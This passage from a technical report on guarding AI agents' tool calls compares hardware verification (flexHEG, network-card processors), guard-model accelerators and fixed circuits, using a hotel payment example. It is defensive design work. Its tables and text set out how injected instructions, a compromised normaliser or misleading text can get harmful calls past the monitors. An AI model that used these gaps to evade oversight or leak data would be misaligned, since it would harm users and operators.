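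The guarantee processor could read all data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers several places for it and finds the network card the most promising for outside developers. A card on the data path can observe what passes between chips without relying on their internal workings. It might also read the chip's memory. The card would encrypt outgoing data itself, so it could read the data before encrypting it.

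Such a processor could in principle inspect tool calls, but it is awkwardly placed to do so. Petrie and Aarne note that an individual chip may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. A model produces a call as a series of token numbers, which software elsewhere turns into JSON. The guarantee processor would have to find those numbers among other data and decode them. Petrie and Aarne also expect it to read only a small fraction of the data that passes. A sample may be enough to verify how a company uses its chips, but a guard that read a random 1 per cent of calls would have a 99 per cent chance of missing any particular harmful call.

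The data rates are another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encrypting all the traffic on the fast link between chips in Nvidia's H100, which carries 900 gigabytes a second. Encryption and authentication take about 75 operations per byte, and the chip can do 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second:

(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 0.034

So encryption would use about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. The method can be this fast because it encrypts each block separately, which lets hardware work on many blocks at once. The JSON circuits described earlier read one byte after another, and keeping up with that link would take 300,000 of the fastest. Tool calls are a tiny part of the traffic, which is a good reason to check them after they leave the chips.

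Little of flexHEG has been built. The one prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power consumption, and the rest is a research plan. They estimate that new chips with the processor built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development. Adding the processor to existing systems could take two to four years if integration proves easy. The rules in the processor could change more quickly, because it would accept any update signed by enough of the authorised parties.

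Software can also prove some claims about computing without new chips, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* says such proofs remain "egregiously expensive" for AI. This is an argument for special hardware when a company has to convince outsiders who don't trust it. A company that inspects its own agent's messages doesn't have this problem because it already controls the software.

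### Hardware that runs a guard model

Hardware devices differ greatly in what they can check. *In-Network Memory Access* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of processor on programmable network cards: FPGAs, engines for particular jobs such as matching regular expressions in packets, and general processors for network, storage and security work. A regular expression engine can find a payment card number quickly, but it has the limits on nesting described earlier.

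An accelerator that runs a guard model is different again. d-Matrix's *LLM Network Firewall* (2026) describes one that works beside a company's firewall, after the firewall has terminated TLS. The firewall's pattern rules run first. A small model then screens the text, and a larger one, Llama Guard 3, judges what remains unclear. d-Matrix sells the accelerators, so its results are a vendor's claims:

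- Its server handled seven times as much text as an Nvidia H100 system.
- In a 45-minute test, 99 per cent of checks finished within 55 to 65 milliseconds.
- The combined models reached an F1 score above 70 per cent.

In that test, the server ran at about three-quarters of its capacity while receiving 40 records a second, each 8,192 bytes (only 2.6 megabits a second in total). The accuracy tests used collections of prompt injections, jailbreaks and toxic text. d-Matrix gives no results for tool calls, so its F1 score doesn't show how well the system would judge one, such as a payment.

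The choice of chip can change a guard model's verdicts. Accelerators often store a model's numbers at reduced precision to save time. d-Matrix simulated the effect on Llama Guard 3 using 1,142 prompts. One common 8-bit format changed 12 verdicts, ten of them from unsafe to safe. The format used in d-Matrix's product changed three, all from safe to unsafe. d-Matrix may have chosen a comparison that favours its product, but a company that moves its guard model to new hardware should still test it again.

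The hardsec argument doesn't apply to such an accelerator because it runs a large body of software, and an attacker may also mislead the model through the text itself. The design also fails open, so if the extra system is overloaded or unavailable, traffic continues under the firewall's pattern rules alone. d-Matrix presents this as an advantage because the new system can't interrupt a company's traffic, but a guard for payments should fail closed.

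### Comparing hardware and software

The table compares a fixed circuit with ordinary software and with an accelerator that runs a guard model. The speeds come from separate tests with different messages, so the comparison is only rough.

| | Software parser and rules | Fixed circuit | Accelerator running a guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats | Any with a parser, including email and archives | One chosen format, with a fixed stack if it nests | Any text within the input limit, but with no guarantee that the model reads the structure correctly |
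| Judging meaning | Only conditions written in advance | Only what its grammar and comparisons express | Yes, with errors |
| Exposure to compromise | A flaw may let an attacker take over the filter | A mistake may pass a bad message but can't run the attacker's code | Flaws in its software, and text that misleads the model |
| Speed | Under a microsecond for a short message in O'Connor's test | 10 to 24 megabits a second for JSON | 2.6 megabits a second in d-Matrix's test |
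| Time to update | As long as testing and deployment take | New circuit, tests and reload for each new grammar | Short for a written policy, longer for retraining |
| Cost | Ordinary servers, and the work of writing parsers | Special equipment and specialist engineers | An accelerator server, which d-Matrix rates at 6 kilowatts |
| Readable content | Available in the harness or after TLS ends | Another component usually has to decrypt first | Another component usually has to decrypt first |

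Speed is a weak reason to choose a circuit over a program unless both have been tested on the same messages. The hardsec argument is stronger, and it matters most for protecting a system that an attacker would work hard to reach, provided the messages have a simple format that rarely changes. Software is usually the better choice for a hotel agent that gets new tools every week.

A circuit can also improve coverage if its cable is the only way out of a machine, because every outgoing message then has to pass through the circuit, whichever program sent it. But the circuit can't stop actions whose effects stay inside the machine, such as deleting a local file, so the operator still needs checks in the harness or the kernel.

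### A payment through three stages

The three kinds of checker can work together. Take the hotel deposit again: 240 euros to supplier `SUP-0107` for booking R-4821. The following design applies transform and verify to the call and then adds a guard model:

```
normaliser (software)   parses the call and writes a short record
circuit                 checks the record, keeps it, sends a copy on
guard model             reads the guest's request and the copy
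circuit                 releases the record only if the guard allows it
executor                makes the payment described in the record
```

The normaliser parses the model's JSON, including any embedded text, and rejects anything ambiguous. It then writes the values in fixed positions:

```
0107,00240,EUR,4821,01
```

The last field replaces the free-text reason in the original call with a code, such as 01 for a deposit. The circuit accepts only suppliers 0107 and 0233, amounts from 1 to 500 euros and four reason codes. It also adds up the day's payments and rejects any that would bring the total above 1,000 euros.

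The guard model then judges whether the guest wanted this payment. The guest's request must reach the guard directly from the chat service, because a compromised normaliser could otherwise rewrite it to match the payment. Ordinary software beside the guard checks whether booking 4821 belongs to the guest. The guard returns only "allow" or "refuse". It can't change the record, because the circuit keeps its own copy and releases that one.

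The circuit adds very little delay. At the speeds reported earlier, it would check the 22 characters in about 11 microseconds, while a guard model like Uber's would take about two thousand times as long.

Different limits survive depending on which stage an attacker controls:

| Compromised stage | What the attacker could do | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Normaliser | Submit any record in the permitted form | The circuit's limits and the guard's comparison with the request |
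| Guard model | Get an unwanted payment approved | The circuit's limits |
| Normaliser and guard model | Pay the two suppliers up to 1,000 euros a day | The circuit's limits |
| Circuit, through a mistake or its management path | Get a record released that breaks the limits or lacks approval | The normaliser's checks, and any that the executor repeats |
| Executor | Make any payment that its credentials permit | Limits set by the bank |

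The third row is the strongest argument for the circuit, because an attacker who controls both pieces of software still can't pay a stranger or exceed the daily total. If all the stages ran as programs on one computer, an attacker who took over the normaliser might be able to take over the others too. A small checking program on a separate computer would provide some of the same protection for less money, but it would depend on that computer's operating system and processor.

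The design has weak points. The list of suppliers sometimes has to change, and whoever can change it can decide who gets paid. The return path is also harder to protect, because the hotel's reply contains ordinary sentences, which no software can reduce to a few digits without losing information the agent may need. A circuit could check the extracted text's length and whether its characters are permitted, but the guard model would have to judge the rest.

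### Well-formed but harmful calls

A circuit, like any check of form, will pass a harmful call that is well formed. If an injected instruction caused the deposit, the record would be identical to the one above, and neither a faster circuit nor a more detailed grammar would help.

A circuit can limit how much harm a well-formed call can cause. The format above allows 2 suppliers, 500 amounts, 10,000 booking numbers and 4 reasons, which makes 40 million possible records, so each record can carry about 25 bits of information. The original 140-character `reason` field could carry about 920 bits, assuming 95 printable characters. An attacker who controls the record can still waste the guest's money within the daily limit, but can't fit the guest's home address in a single payment.

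This answer depends on the tool. A payment or a change of dates fits into a few short fields. But a tool that sends an email needs free text, and one that runs a program needs code. A circuit could check little in these beyond the length, the permitted characters and, for an email, the recipient. For those tools, the decision depends almost entirely on the guard model or on a person who reads the call.
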